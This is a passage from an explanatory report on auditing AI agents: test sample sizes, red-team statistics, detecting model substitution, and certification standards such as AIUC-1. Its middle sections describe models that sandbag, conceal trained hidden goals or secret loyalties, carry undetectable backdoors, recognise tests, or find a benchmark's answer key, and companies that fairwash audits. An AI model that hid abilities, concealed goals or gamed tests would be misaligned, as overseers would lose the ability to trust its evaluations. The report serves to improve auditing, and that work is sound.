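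The same arithmetic shows how many conversations an auditor must test to support a pass. Suppose the criterion allows at most 5 wrong refund promises per 1,000 conversations. If the auditor tests 1,000 conversations and finds 4 wrong promises, the interval runs from about 1 to 10 per 1,000, so the test doesn't show that the agent meets the criterion. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is under 5 per 1,000, the auditor needs about 600 conversations with no wrong promises, 950 with one, or 1,830 with four. An agent whose true rate is 4 per 1,000 would need a test of roughly 14,000 conversations because its rate is so close to the limit, while a much better agent would need far fewer.

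The parties should also agree on how many times the company may take the test. An agent whose true rate is exactly at the limit has about a 5 per cent chance of passing such a test by luck. If the company can take it ten times with fresh conversations and show its customers only the best result, the chance rises to 40 per cent. The report should therefore list every attempt.

Showing that a repair worked can take thousands of trials. Suppose the company believes it has cut the agent's failure rate from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. Kaur calculates that a test needs about 3,679 trials of each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting such an improvement. With 520 trials of each, the chance is about 23 per cent.

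### Paired tests for discrimination

When an auditor tests a hiring tool with pairs of CVs that differ only in the name, experience and education cannot explain any difference in the tool's outputs.

Suppose an auditor submits 1,000 pairs, each with one man's name and one woman's. In 910 pairs the tool makes the same decision about both applicants. In 60 it accepts only the man, and in 30 only the woman. McNemar's test uses just the 90 pairs with different decisions. If the name made no difference, each of these would be equally likely to favour either applicant, so the auditor would expect about 45 each way. The test statistic is

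(60 − 30)² / (60 + 30) = 900 / 90 = 10

The *p*-value is about 0.002, so a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about twice in 1,000 such tests. The tool accepts men 3 percentage points more often than otherwise identical women, with a 95 per cent interval of roughly 1 to 5 points.

A small test can easily miss a bias of this size. With 100 pairs and the same proportions, the split would be 6 to 3, the statistic would be 1, and the *p*-value would be 0.32. The employer could truthfully report that the audit found no statistically significant bias, even though the estimated gap would still be 3 points.

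The pairs also have to be independent. If the auditor makes all 1,000 from only 20 original CVs, the result may depend on unusual features of a few of them. An auditor who compares 20 groups should expect about one "significant" result by luck alone at the usual 5 per cent threshold, so each comparison needs a stricter threshold.

Randomness in the tool's decisions is a smaller problem. The tool may decide differently about two copies of the same CV, but it will favour each copy equally often, so the randomness can hide a real bias but won't create a false one. The auditor can submit some identical pairs to measure how much of the disagreement is noise. The auditor could also send the customer-service agent pairs of refund requests that differ only in the shopper's name, to see whether it grants refunds more readily to shoppers with certain names.

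### Searching for worse failures

Red teamers look for the worst thing they can make a system do. With only black-box access, they can write attacks by hand, or have a program try many variations and keep the ones that come closest to working. Casper and colleagues also list attacks that testers develop on another model, whose internals they can see, and then try on the target. Trout and colleagues recommend long exchanges, because an agent that refuses a request at first may comply by the tenth message.

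The number of successful attacks doesn't measure how often ordinary shoppers will encounter a failure, because the red team chose its inputs to cause failures. The most useful finding is usually how severe the failure was and how much effort it took. An insurer learns more from "the agent revealed a full address after six messages from someone with no technical skill" than from "the agent resisted 97 per cent of attacks".

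A high resistance rate can be especially misleading if attackers can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 tries and a 95 per cent chance in 300. A program can send 300 messages in minutes unless a per-user rate limit prevents it.

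Real attempts are rarely fully independent. If the attack works on 1 per cent of accounts and never on the others, repeating it on the same account does not help. But an attacker who learns from each refusal may succeed more often than the formula predicts.

The risk also depends on how much progress an attacker loses after a refusal. Suppose an attack has four steps, each of which works 10 per cent of the time. If one refusal sends the attacker back to the beginning, a complete attempt succeeds only once in 10,000 times, and testers who made 3,000 complete attempts would probably never see it work. But if the attacker can retry each step until it works, the attack takes about 40 tries on average. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) concludes that evaluators can use a test record with no successful attacks to put an upper limit on the risk from a series of attempts only if they also have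 a model of how far each refusal sets the attacker back.

When a red team finds nothing, readers need to know how good the team is. Kaur suggests trying the same procedure on a system known to be weak. Suppose a team breaks weak systems 90 per cent of the time and sound ones 10 per cent of the time. If a customer thinks a new agent is equally likely to be weak or sound, and the team fails to break it, the chance that the agent is weak falls from 50 to 10 per cent. A second team could advertise the same 90 per cent success rate on weak systems but also break 85 per cent of sound ones, in which case its failure to break the agent would lower the chance only to 40 per cent.

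Kaur also warns against counting every message in a red-team campaign as a separate trial. A tester who sends 100 messages, adapting each to the last reply, has completed one trial. A second trial would require starting again with a different tester or a new automated search that shares nothing with the earlier one.

### Checking which model customers receive

These results apply only to the system the auditor tested. The company might later switch to a cheaper model, or its supplier might do so without telling the company. Most customers' software sends requests to a model through an application programming interface (API), and the customers see only the text that comes back.

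Auditors can compare that text with output from a trusted copy of the model. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) proposed a two-sample test, which asks whether two sets of outputs could plausibly have come from the same source. The auditor sends the same prompts to both systems several times and counts how many character positions match in each pair of replies to the same prompt. The distance between the systems is

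average match within the trusted copy + average match within the API − 2 × average match between them

If replies match in 40 positions on average, both within each system and between the two, the distance is 40 + 40 − 80, or zero. If replies from different systems match in only 25 positions, the distance is 40 + 40 − 50, or 30. To see whether chance could explain a distance that large, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and recalculates the distance each time. If the real distance is larger than 95 per cent of the shuffled ones, the auditor flags the API.

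With about 10 replies to each of 25 prompts, the test typically detected 77 per cent of changes such as compressing a model or adding a hidden watermark to its text. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints, each offering one of Meta's Llama models through one provider, in the summer of 2024. They flagged 11, at a cost of less than $1 per audit. Some differed from the genuine model about as much as an entirely different model would. (Liang co-founded Together AI, one of the providers whose endpoints all passed, as the paper discloses.)

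Unofficial resellers may be worse. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, checked 24 endpoints from three services that resell access to well-known models, and 11 failed an identity test. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 84 per cent of a set of medical questions correctly through the official API, but only about 37 per cent through the resellers. Zhang and colleagues do not infer intent, and their figures cover only three of the 17 such services they identified.

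A flagged API doesn't prove fraud, because the provider may have compressed the model to save money or added hidden instructions, known as a system prompt. In *AgentProv* (2026), Wang, Zhao and colleagues left five models unchanged and varied only the system prompt. Gao and colleagues' test wrongly reported a different model in 10 of 15 cases, and a single blank space was sometimes enough to cause the error. A newer method, from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025), was wrong in 8 of 15. It needs only one API reply per prompt, which it ranks against many replies from a local copy.

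Wang and colleagues' own test is based on what an agent does instead of what it writes. They offer the agent several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar programs, and record which one it picks. Models have stable preferences, and hidden instructions seldom change them. The test made one mistake in the same 15 cases and distinguished the models in all 630 pairs of different models. It takes about 1,000 queries and typically costs well under $1. It accepted seven of nine commercial endpoints, while the older tests accepted one and two. Nobody outside the providers knows which verdicts were right.

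A provider can also save money by substituting a cheaper model for only some requests. Wang and colleagues' test missed both substitutions they tried when the genuine model still answered half of the requests. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed for this problem. It measures how surprising each reply would be if it came from the advertised model, adjusts for settings that affect all the replies, and counts those that are still unusually surprising. In tests with 200 requests, 10 per cent of them answered by a substitute, it usually detected a clearly different model. It did much worse with an older version of the same model, detecting it between 0 and 69 per cent of the time, depending on the version's provider and the test settings.

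*API-TAIL*'s method wrongly flagged honest providers at most 7 per cent of the time. An audit costs less than $0.16 in API charges, but the auditor needs a copy of the advertised model's weights. The method therefore can't be used on closed models such as the one the forty-person company rents.

An auditor checking a reseller of a closed model can use the developer's official API as the trusted copy. *KBF* (2026) does this with questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions in its main experiment, with no false alarms in 16 controls, and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints in the field. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) aims to estimate what share of traffic a provider has diverted. It criticises earlier methods for fixing the number of queries in advance, because auditors then can't tell how much it will cost to reach a given error rate.

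Better detection can reduce the number of requests these tests need only up to a point. Even an auditor who could recognise a substitute from a single reply would need 29 requests for a 95 per cent chance of encountering one if the provider diverted 10 per cent of requests, and 299 if it diverted 1 per cent.

The customer-service company's auditor can use the same methods to check the agent itself. On the day of the test, the auditor saves the agent's replies to a few hundred private prompts. Later, the auditor sends the same prompts to the agent that shoppers use and compares its replies with the saved ones. Text-based tests are sensitive to hidden instructions, which is an advantage here because an agent with new instructions is not the one that passed the test, even if the underlying model is the same.

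## What black-box tests miss, and what further access adds

An auditor can query the right model thousands of times, analyse the answers correctly and still give a misleading pass. This usually happens because the test differed from ordinary use. Users may write things no tester thought of, the model may respond differently to inputs that look like a test, or the company may have prepared for the test.

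### Unusual inputs and rare triggers

Suppose the customer-service agent invents refund policies only when a shopper pastes in an old promotional email. If no test conversation includes such an email, the auditor will measure a failure rate of zero, however many conversations it runs. Complaints can expose the problem later. If the test found no invented policies but retailers report 15 per 10,000 conversations, the test conversations were probably too unlike real ones. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) notes that outside researchers and users often see behaviour that may not emerge in controlled tests.

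Black-box tests can also miss failures that are rare or deliberately planted. One kind of planted failure is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when its input contains a particular signal. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) summarises a proof by Goldwasser and colleagues that, for any type of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no efficient test can detect through queries alone. The proof relies on digital signatures, a standard cryptographic tool.

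Experiments with language models support the same conclusion. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) describes models that researchers trained to secretly favour one party. Five query techniques never found the loyalty, even when the auditors knew what activated it. The auditors did modestly better once they knew whom the models favoured. An auditor should therefore look for odd answers that cluster around one topic or customer, and ask who was able to alter the training data.

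### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 12 models could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. The main score is roughly the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so guessing scores 0.5. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model in each closed-source family scored highest. The scores depend partly on the choice of transcripts. In one experiment, about 11 per cent of the variation in the models' ratings came from which AI model had written the real-use transcripts.

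The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely, but also an experiment in which adding or removing such remarks barely changed open-weight models' answers. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) discusses training by OpenAI and Apollo Research that reduced covert behaviour but also made models more aware of their situation. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from models recognising the test.

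The most visible sign that a model recognises a test is a remark about being tested. Claude Opus 4.7 made such remarks in roughly 9 per cent of transcripts in one alignment evaluation. A low rate is only weak evidence that a model doesn't recognise tests, because it can recognise one without mentioning it. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found extremely low rates in its own tests and treats them only as a lower bound. An auditor can also give the model the same task once as an obvious test and once in a form rebuilt from real records, to see whether its behaviour changes.

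*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that one outside evaluator declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. An insurer would learn more from that refusal than from a clean score that the evaluator didn't believe. Test recognition is probably a minor concern for the refund agent, because most of its errors come from misreading a policy, and knowing about the test wouldn't help it read the policy better.

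### Deliberate underperformance

A model passes a test for dangerous abilities by doing badly, so it would look safe if it hid its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested whether auditors could detect models that hide some of their ability. One team prepared five models, two of which did this. A second team spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining the models' activations. It classified only one model correctly, missing one sandbagger and wrongly flagging the other three models. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two correctly, fewer than the 2.5 expected on average from tossing a coin.

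After the auditors trained the two sandbagging models on a single correct answer from the test, both performed at their full level. But some honest models improved too, so a jump in the score is a warning sign of sandbagging but doesn't prove it. An auditor who only wants to know what a model can do can use the higher score without that proof.

The game involved one team of auditors and five final models, too few to estimate how often auditors would fail. The team that built the models also tried to fool the auditors, as a malicious developer might, so accidental sandbagging could be easier to find.

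### Companies that prepare for the audit

A company that can tell an auditor's queries from its customers' can answer them differently. Researchers call this fairwashing when the aim is to hide discrimination. Advance notice of an audit makes such manipulation easier, and *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) points out that regulatory practice currently requires auditors to give that notice.

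Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, a paper they later revised, prove that an auditor who relies only on the company's audit interface can't detect a manipulation that meets the fairness threshold. More queries don't help. The proof assumes that the company knows which queries come from the auditor and how the auditor measures fairness. The revised paper also gives a real example of mismatched sources. Researchers who studied TikTok around the 2024 European elections found that its official API often didn't match what ordinary users could see. They could tell only because they had both sources. (A technical fault can also cause a discrepancy, so it doesn't prove intent.)

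An auditor is better able to catch a company manipulating its answers if it has some correct answers of its own. In the 2025 experiments by Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the auditor compared a company's answers with labelled examples and grew suspicious if too many were wrong. The company could still hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups. When the auditor used more examples, up to 5,000, the hidden gap shrank to zero for an easy task, judging whether a person in a photograph was smiling. It did not reach zero in the other cases, because even unmanipulated models make enough mistakes on harder tasks that the auditor can't tell manipulation from ordinary error. The auditor also has to keep its examples secret, since a company that knows them can choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

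A second source of data can be useful even when it is imperfect. In a test on census data, the auditor checked the company's answers against records the company didn't control, and had to infer each person's gender from their name. It was right 94.2 per cent of the time, so even an honest company would produce about 7 mismatches in 127 checks. If the company had altered a tenth of its answers, the expected share of mismatches would be

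0.1 × 0.942 + 0.9 × 0.058 = 14.6 per cent,

or about 19 of the 127. With 127 such checks out of 750 queries in all, the method detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time. The auditor must work out its own error rate from independent data. Otherwise the company could pass off its manipulation as noise.

A company can also pass the audit honestly and change its system afterwards. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, suppose that the new system has to repeat only the answers the auditor has already seen. They prove that the company can then always widen the gap between two groups' acceptance rates by at least

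(*N* − *B*) / *s*

where *B* is the number of cases the auditor checked and *s* is the size of the larger group. *N* is the number of decisions that the company could reverse to widen the gap.

Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and the hiring tool accepts 400 of each. To favour men as much as possible, the company would reverse its 600 rejections of men and its 400 acceptances of women, so *N* is 1,000. If the auditor had checked 200 of those cases, the company could still reverse the other 800, which would widen the gap in acceptance rates from zero to 80 percentage points. Few employers would want a tool that extreme, and in experiments with ordinary models the change was smaller than the formula allows. But an auditor should still use new cases for a retest, because the altered tool would pass the old ones perfectly.

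### Leaked questions and later changes

A model that can search the web may find the answers to a test there, even if the developer never trains on the questions. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had found the answer key to BrowseComp, a test of web research, according to *The Evaluation Differential*.

A much better score on old questions than on new, private ones suggests a leak, but the new questions may just be harder. The auditor can check by giving both sets to a model that has no web access and finished training before either set existed. If that model also does worse on the new set, difficulty explains at least part of the gap.

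Brundage and colleagues warn that even an accurate result can become misleading within days or weeks. Besides periodic reviews and retests after major changes, they suggest continuous automated checks of things that change quickly, such as an API's behaviour.

### The argument against relying on queries

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 for giving auditors more than query access, partly because no finite number of queries can generally rule out a failure. They added that an auditor with only queries can't test the parts of a system separately. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a weapon, the auditor can't tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a filter blocked the answer.

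Casper and colleagues also argued that deeper access gives auditors better tools, including ways to look for evidence that a problem is absent. They give the example of a model that may pander to users' politics. An auditor who can only query the model can collect conversations in which it didn't pander, but it might pander in the next one. Showing that nothing in the model's activations distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones would be stronger evidence, because the model would have no basis for treating them differently.

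Much of the evidence from Casper and colleagues is now dated because it concerned models such as GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. The clearest advantage for gradient-based attacks came from image recognition, and Casper and colleagues acknowledged that some query-only attacks were competitive against language models. They also noted that researchers had used the internals of open models to develop several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2. An auditor without access to a model's weights can also develop attacks on open models and try them on the model being audited.

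Black-box tests can't prove that a failure is impossible, but many customers don't need that proof. An insurer that wants to know how often an AI agent promises incorrect refunds needs a good sample of conversations. More access becomes important for finding out whether someone planted a secret loyalty in a model, what the model could do without its filters, or whether the developer trained it on the test. Even then, it isn't obvious which kind of access is most useful.

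### Experiments with planted flaws

In an auditing game, researchers give a model a secret flaw and auditors try to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a goal and conceal it, then had four teams investigate. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. This suggests that access helps, but one unsuccessful team is weak evidence. Because that team lacked both the weights and the data, it is also unclear which made the difference.

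Anthropic then gave the same task to AI agents equipped with chat, interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025) reports that a single agent found the goal 13 per cent of the time and tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42 per cent. The interpretability tools and the data search were both key to success. The researchers had developed the agent on this same task, so it might do worse elsewhere.

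In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a much larger comparison. They trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or subtly favouring Russia's interests, and taught the models not to confess. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, for a total of 896 investigations per set. It had ten guesses each time and succeeded if any was right.

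| What the agent could do besides chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing more | 35.5% |
| Have the model continue plain text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Have the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Write the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Use any one of these three techniques without the help | 34.5–35.0% |
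| Read transcripts from an automated red-teaming tool | 30.9% |
| Alter the model's activations to make it more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, but they require the auditor to control the raw text that the model receives, which a chat window doesn't allow. A contract that gives the auditor only an ordinary customer account might rule these tools out.

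Tools that use activations raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on average on the models that were easiest to audit, but lowered it by 3 to 4 points on models with stronger training against confession. No tool of any kind improved the rate by more than 2.1 points on the hardest group.

Other experiments give mixed results on how useful a model's internals are to auditors. *Localize-and-Detect* (2026) describes a method for finding tasks on which someone has poisoned a model's training. The method put the poisoned task among the top three suspects for 66 models, while two methods that compared internal values did so for 29 and 25. The paper calls its method black-box, but it requires next-word probabilities and the original model from before the tuning. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025), information from a model's internals improved auditors' results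 in most settings, but the researchers had trained one of the models in a way that made these tools unrealistically effective.

How researchers plant a flaw may affect which tools seem to work. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, retrained 80 models that followed hidden decision rules, keeping the rules but changing the training method. One interpretability tool improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. Flaws that arise by accident in a commercial model may differ from any that researchers plant.

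Human judgement also helps. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave an Anthropic researcher five models, three of which they had trained to openly sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 test transcripts. The researcher read some of the most suspicious ones and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The automated auditor's own scores and summary identified only one saboteur, because a few damning transcripts got lost among the rest. The saboteurs misbehaved mainly in Anthropic's own coding work, so an auditor who didn't know what that work looked like would have had a harder task.

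So far, the evidence from these experiments is stronger for giving auditors training data, permission to train the model and information about how people use it than for letting them read its activations. That could change as interpretability tools improve and more capable agents learn to use them. Anthropic's staff took part in most of this research, and two of the games used the company's own models, so outside replication would be valuable.

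### Errors and risks of deeper access

Access to a model's internals can mislead auditors too. In the sandbagging game, the auditors used probes, simple classifiers that check a model's activations for signs of deception. The probes correctly flagged one sandbagger but wrongly flagged honest models with harmless quirks. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* relays a warning that probes meant to detect whether a model recognizes a test can respond to the prompt's format. When Sheshadri and colleagues altered activations to make models more honest, the models often confessed to faults they didn't have.

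Full access can't always expose a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for one type of model much simpler than a chatbot, a backdoor can stay hidden from an auditor who has every weight and all the training data. The proof assumes that a particular mathematical problem is hard to solve.

The company often chooses which documents and data to hand over, so omissions can mislead the auditor. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) studies how a company can pass a fairness audit by manipulating the data it submits, and which statistical tests can detect this. An auditor is safer drawing its own sample from the complete records.

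Deeper access also creates more opportunities to steal a model. Even if the weights stay on the developer's servers, an auditor who can request certain internal values may be able to use them to reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues therefore suggest a process in which the developer can object to a specific request and someone else rules on it.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | What it can reveal | Main cost | What it can miss |
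|---|---|---|---|
| Unannounced retests from ordinary customer accounts | Special treatment of the auditor, and changes since the audit | Little for the queries, but the contract must allow them | Manipulation, if the company recognises the accounts |
| Samples of real conversations, chosen by the auditor | Unusual inputs and rare failures | Reading time and privacy protection | Records the company deleted, and failures that look like normal answers |
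| New, private test questions | Leaks, and tuning to the old test | Experts' time | Leaks of the new questions after their first use |
| Training the model on the developer's servers | Hidden abilities | Computing, engineers and the developer's consent | Whether the model was hiding the ability or has just learned it |
| Work with weights and documents in a secure room | Flaws in internals, and skipped safety steps | Specialists, travel and the developer's staff time | Well-hidden backdoors, and documents the company withholds |

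Real conversations are the most practical source of further evidence about an AI agent. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) lists the records a business can hold when it deploys someone else's model, including conversation logs, the instructions in force and each tool the agent used. The forty-person company could share these records without asking the frontier developer, if its contracts and privacy law allow it. A program could then compare every refund the agent promised last month with the retailer's policy, and a person could read the conversations where the two didn't match.

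Secure rooms make more sense for frontier developers. The International Atomic Energy Agency employs over 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear sites, and AI auditing has no comparable workforce. Casper and colleagues also describe a cheaper arrangement, in which auditors write their tests on a mock model and the developer runs them on the real one. The auditor must then trust the developer to run the tests on the right model and return all the results.

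How much to spend on an audit depends on the harm a missed flaw could do. *AI Integrity* (2026) considers queries alone insufficient for national security purposes and recommends combining tests of a model's internals with audits of its training data. A retailer worried about how its AI agent handles refunds can reasonably settle for a good sample of real conversations and a few surprise retests. The agent's vendor couldn't offer access to the weights anyway, because it rents the model.

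## Choosing a standard and certifying an AI agent against it

The forty-person company's retailers and insurer may all want proof that its customer-service agent works. A separate audit for each of them would take a lot of time and money. With a published standard, an auditor can check the agent against one list of requirements, and the company can show the result to anyone who asks.

### What an insurer gains from a standard

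An insurer can refuse to cover companies that don't meet a standard. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, by Trout and colleagues, argues that a shared minimum standard makes it harder for insurers to win business by accepting ever riskier applicants when competition is fierce.

Certification saves the underwriter some investigation, because the company has already collected test results, logs and policies for the auditor. But the underwriter still has to ask what the agent is for. Two certified agents might be built on the same model, but a mistake by one that executes trades for a brokerage could cost far more than a mistake by one that summarises documents inside a law firm.

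A certificate can also give the insurer grounds to dispute a claim. Suppose the company tells its insurer that it holds a current certificate, then skips a retest, and the certificate lapses in June. In August the agent grants $400,000 of refunds in error. Trout and colleagues note that such disputes already arise in cyber insurance when a company has misrepresented its certification under ISO 27001, an information-security standard, or let it lapse. The insurer has a much stronger case if the policy makes a current certificate a condition of cover than if the company only stated in its application, truthfully at the time, that it held one.

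Standards may also reduce legal uncertainty. One court ruling can raise the standard of care for every company an insurer covers, and judges can measure reasonable care against a widely used standard. Ohio and Utah go further in cybersecurity by offering a legal defence to businesses that follow recognised frameworks.

Without such a law, a certificate will rarely decide an American negligence case, because courts weigh the cost of a further precaution against the harm it would prevent. Suppose having a person approve large refunds would cost the company $20,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of a $2 million loss from 3 to 1 per cent. The precaution would prevent an average of $40,000 in losses a year (0.02 × $2 million). A court could therefore find the company negligent for omitting it, even if the agent was certified. The records behind the certificate might still help the company show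 what it did to prevent errors.

### Four standards compared

Trout and colleagues compare the four documents below. Trout and some coauthors work for AIUC, which publishes one of them. They disclose this and judge all four on the same points.

| | ISO/IEC 42001 | NIST AI Risk Management Framework | STAR for AI | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer and first release | International Organization for Standardization, with the International Electrotechnical Commission, 2023 | US National Institute of Standards and Technology, 2023 | Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 2025 | AIUC, 2025 |
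| Subject | How an organisation manages all its AI | Risks from all kinds of AI | Mainly the cybersecurity of systems built on language models | Security, safety and reliability of AI agents in business use |
| Technical detail | Little | Moderate, all of it optional | Extensive | Extensive |
| Revision cycle | Probably about five years | Several years | Unknown | Quarterly |
| Certificate available | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
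| Required test score | No | No | No | Yes, according to Trout and colleagues |

ISO/IEC 42001 is a management standard. LRQA's *ISO 42001 Client Information Note* describes a two-stage audit. The auditor first reviews the company's policies, risk plans and internal audits, then returns to see how the company puts them into practice. The company has to test its systems for reliability, but the standard sets no minimum score.

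STAR for AI is based on a list of security controls called the AI Controls Matrix. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers (AP)* call for companies that build AI applications to have an independent audit at least once every 12 months.

The last row of the table needs a qualification. Trout and colleagues write that an agent must meet set benchmarks in quarterly tests to earn an AIUC-1 certificate. The AIUC-1 text released on 15 July 2026 accompanies AIUC's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, a response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. It requires qualified testers, quarterly tests and records of repairs for hallucinations, harmful outputs and off-topic answers, but gives no maximum error rate. A retailer therefore can't tell from the published text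 whether a certified agent invents refund policies once or ten times in 1,000 conversations, and should ask for both the pass mark and the agent's score.

### What each standard requires about hallucinations

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact, such as a refund policy that doesn't exist. The four documents treat this problem very differently.

ISO/IEC 42001 never mentions hallucinations. The nearest control requires an organisation to define and document how it verifies and validates its AI systems. The forty-person company could satisfy that control with a sensible written procedure for testing the agent, and would choose for itself how many errors to tolerate.

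NIST's framework has a companion profile for generative AI, which calls the problem "confabulation" and recommends ways to measure and reduce it. The recommendations are voluntary, and no auditor can issue a certificate for following them. Trout and colleagues still expect American courts to look to NIST's framework more than to ISO/IEC 42001, just as the courts have looked to NIST's cybersecurity documents more than to ISO's.

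STAR for AI has no control specifically for hallucinations. Its general control on checking outputs covers them along with other invalid outputs and points to further resources without prescribing a remedy.

AIUC-1 has three requirements on the subject:

- The company must have safeguards against hallucinated outputs. Suggested examples include fact-checking tools, citations for factual claims and warnings on uncertain answers.
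- Outside experts must test for hallucinations at least every three months. An unofficial copy of the standard, myctrl.tools' *Third-party testing for hallucinations*, lists this as mandatory for agents that produce text or speech.
- The company must have a plan for hallucinations that cause customers substantial financial loss, with named people responsible for carrying it out.

Even here, the company chooses its own safeguards. The refund agent might quote the retailer's policy with a link to the source, or refuse to discuss refunds when it can't find the relevant passage. The main difference from the other three is the quarterly test, in which outsiders measure whether the safeguards work.

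A company choosing between these standards should start from what its customers want to know. AIUC-1 is the closest fit for a retailer asking about one agent's refund errors. ISO/IEC 42001 better suits a buyer who wants to know whether a supplier manages all its AI competently. Sigman (2026) suggests in *What is AIUC-1?* that companies with mature governance begin with ISO/IEC 42001 and those with stronger technical safeguards begin with AIUC-1. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits against both. The NIST framework is free to read and is a reasonable first step for a company that doesn't yet need a certificate.

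### Certifying the customer-service agent

The company first chooses which agent to certify. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC-1 doesn't define "AI agent", so the company has a lot of discretion over what to include. For example, it could certify the agent that answers typed questions and leave out the one that answers the phone. Zeltser advises buyers to find out which tools, model versions and data flows the audit covered.

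AIUC then helps the company compare its existing controls with the standard and fill the gaps. AIUC's response to the Financial Stability Board shows what the evidence might look like for an agent that can issue refunds:

- settings that restrict the agent to approved tools
- limits on the number or value of its transactions
- records of each time it used a tool

Human approval of sensitive actions is a supplemental (optional) control, so a certificate doesn't show that a person approves large refunds. Flagging risky outputs for human review and letting users stop or redirect the agent are also optional.

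Next, AIUC tests the agent itself. The testers try to make it hallucinate, give harmful or off-topic answers, reveal restricted data, or issue unauthorized refunds. They also hide instructions in text the agent reads. LRQA, an AIUC partner, says the testing involves thousands of simulated attacks every quarter.

If the testers get the agent to refund $900 when its limit is $100, the company might move the limit from the agent's written instructions into the payment software, where the agent can't override it. The testers then repeat the attack. Trout and colleagues propose two rounds of auditing with time for repairs in between, and suggest that insurers raise premiums for companies that leave problems unfixed, or decline to renew their cover.

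An accredited auditor checks the company's controls separately. According to Sensiba, one of the audit firms, this includes examining the code, configuration and logs of the live system. BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* describes an audit of governance, policies, processes and operational controls. Sigman puts this audit after the technical tests and Sensiba puts it before them, but both come before the certificate. AIUC reviews the results and issues the certificate. (It also wrote the standard and sells insurance to certified companies, so its interests may conflict.)

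Sigman estimates that the process takes most organisations four to eight weeks. Fin's *AIUC-1 Certification*, from a certified vendor of customer-service agents, gives four to ten weeks. The certificate lasts 12 months, provided the agent undergoes technical testing at least every three months. A full audit follows each year. Zeltser tells buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results as well, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit.

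If the company's agent handles two million conversations a year, it handles about 500,000 in the three months between tests. At 3 costly failures per 10,000 conversations, that means 150 failures. If the company switched to a worse model just after a test and the failure rate rose tenfold, there could be 1,500 failures before the next test.

AIUC-1 partly addresses this by requiring the company to run its own tests before making any change that needs formal approval, but the company decides which changes need approval. An insurer could instead write triggers for retesting into the policy, such as a new model, revised instructions or wider permissions, all of which AIUC lists in its advice to the Financial Stability Board.

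### The July 2026 revision for coding agents

The July 2026 release has 51 requirements in force. Two new ones matter most for agents that write software.

The first concerns passwords, access keys and other secrets. A programmer might paste a key into a conversation, and the agent might copy it into a file that the programmer later publishes. The company must have safeguards against such leaks, for example by scanning what users paste, checking generated files for keys, or having the agent use a secure store.

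The second requires safeguards that steer generated code towards secure patterns, such as using established login libraries instead of the agent writing its own. The suggested controls also include checking that any software package the agent recommends exists. Otherwise an attacker could publish malicious code under a name the agent made up and wait for programmers to install it.

The January 2026 revision of AIUC-1 clarified existing requirements and added controls for voice agents, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained* (2026). AIUC also merged two requirements into others early that year to avoid duplication.

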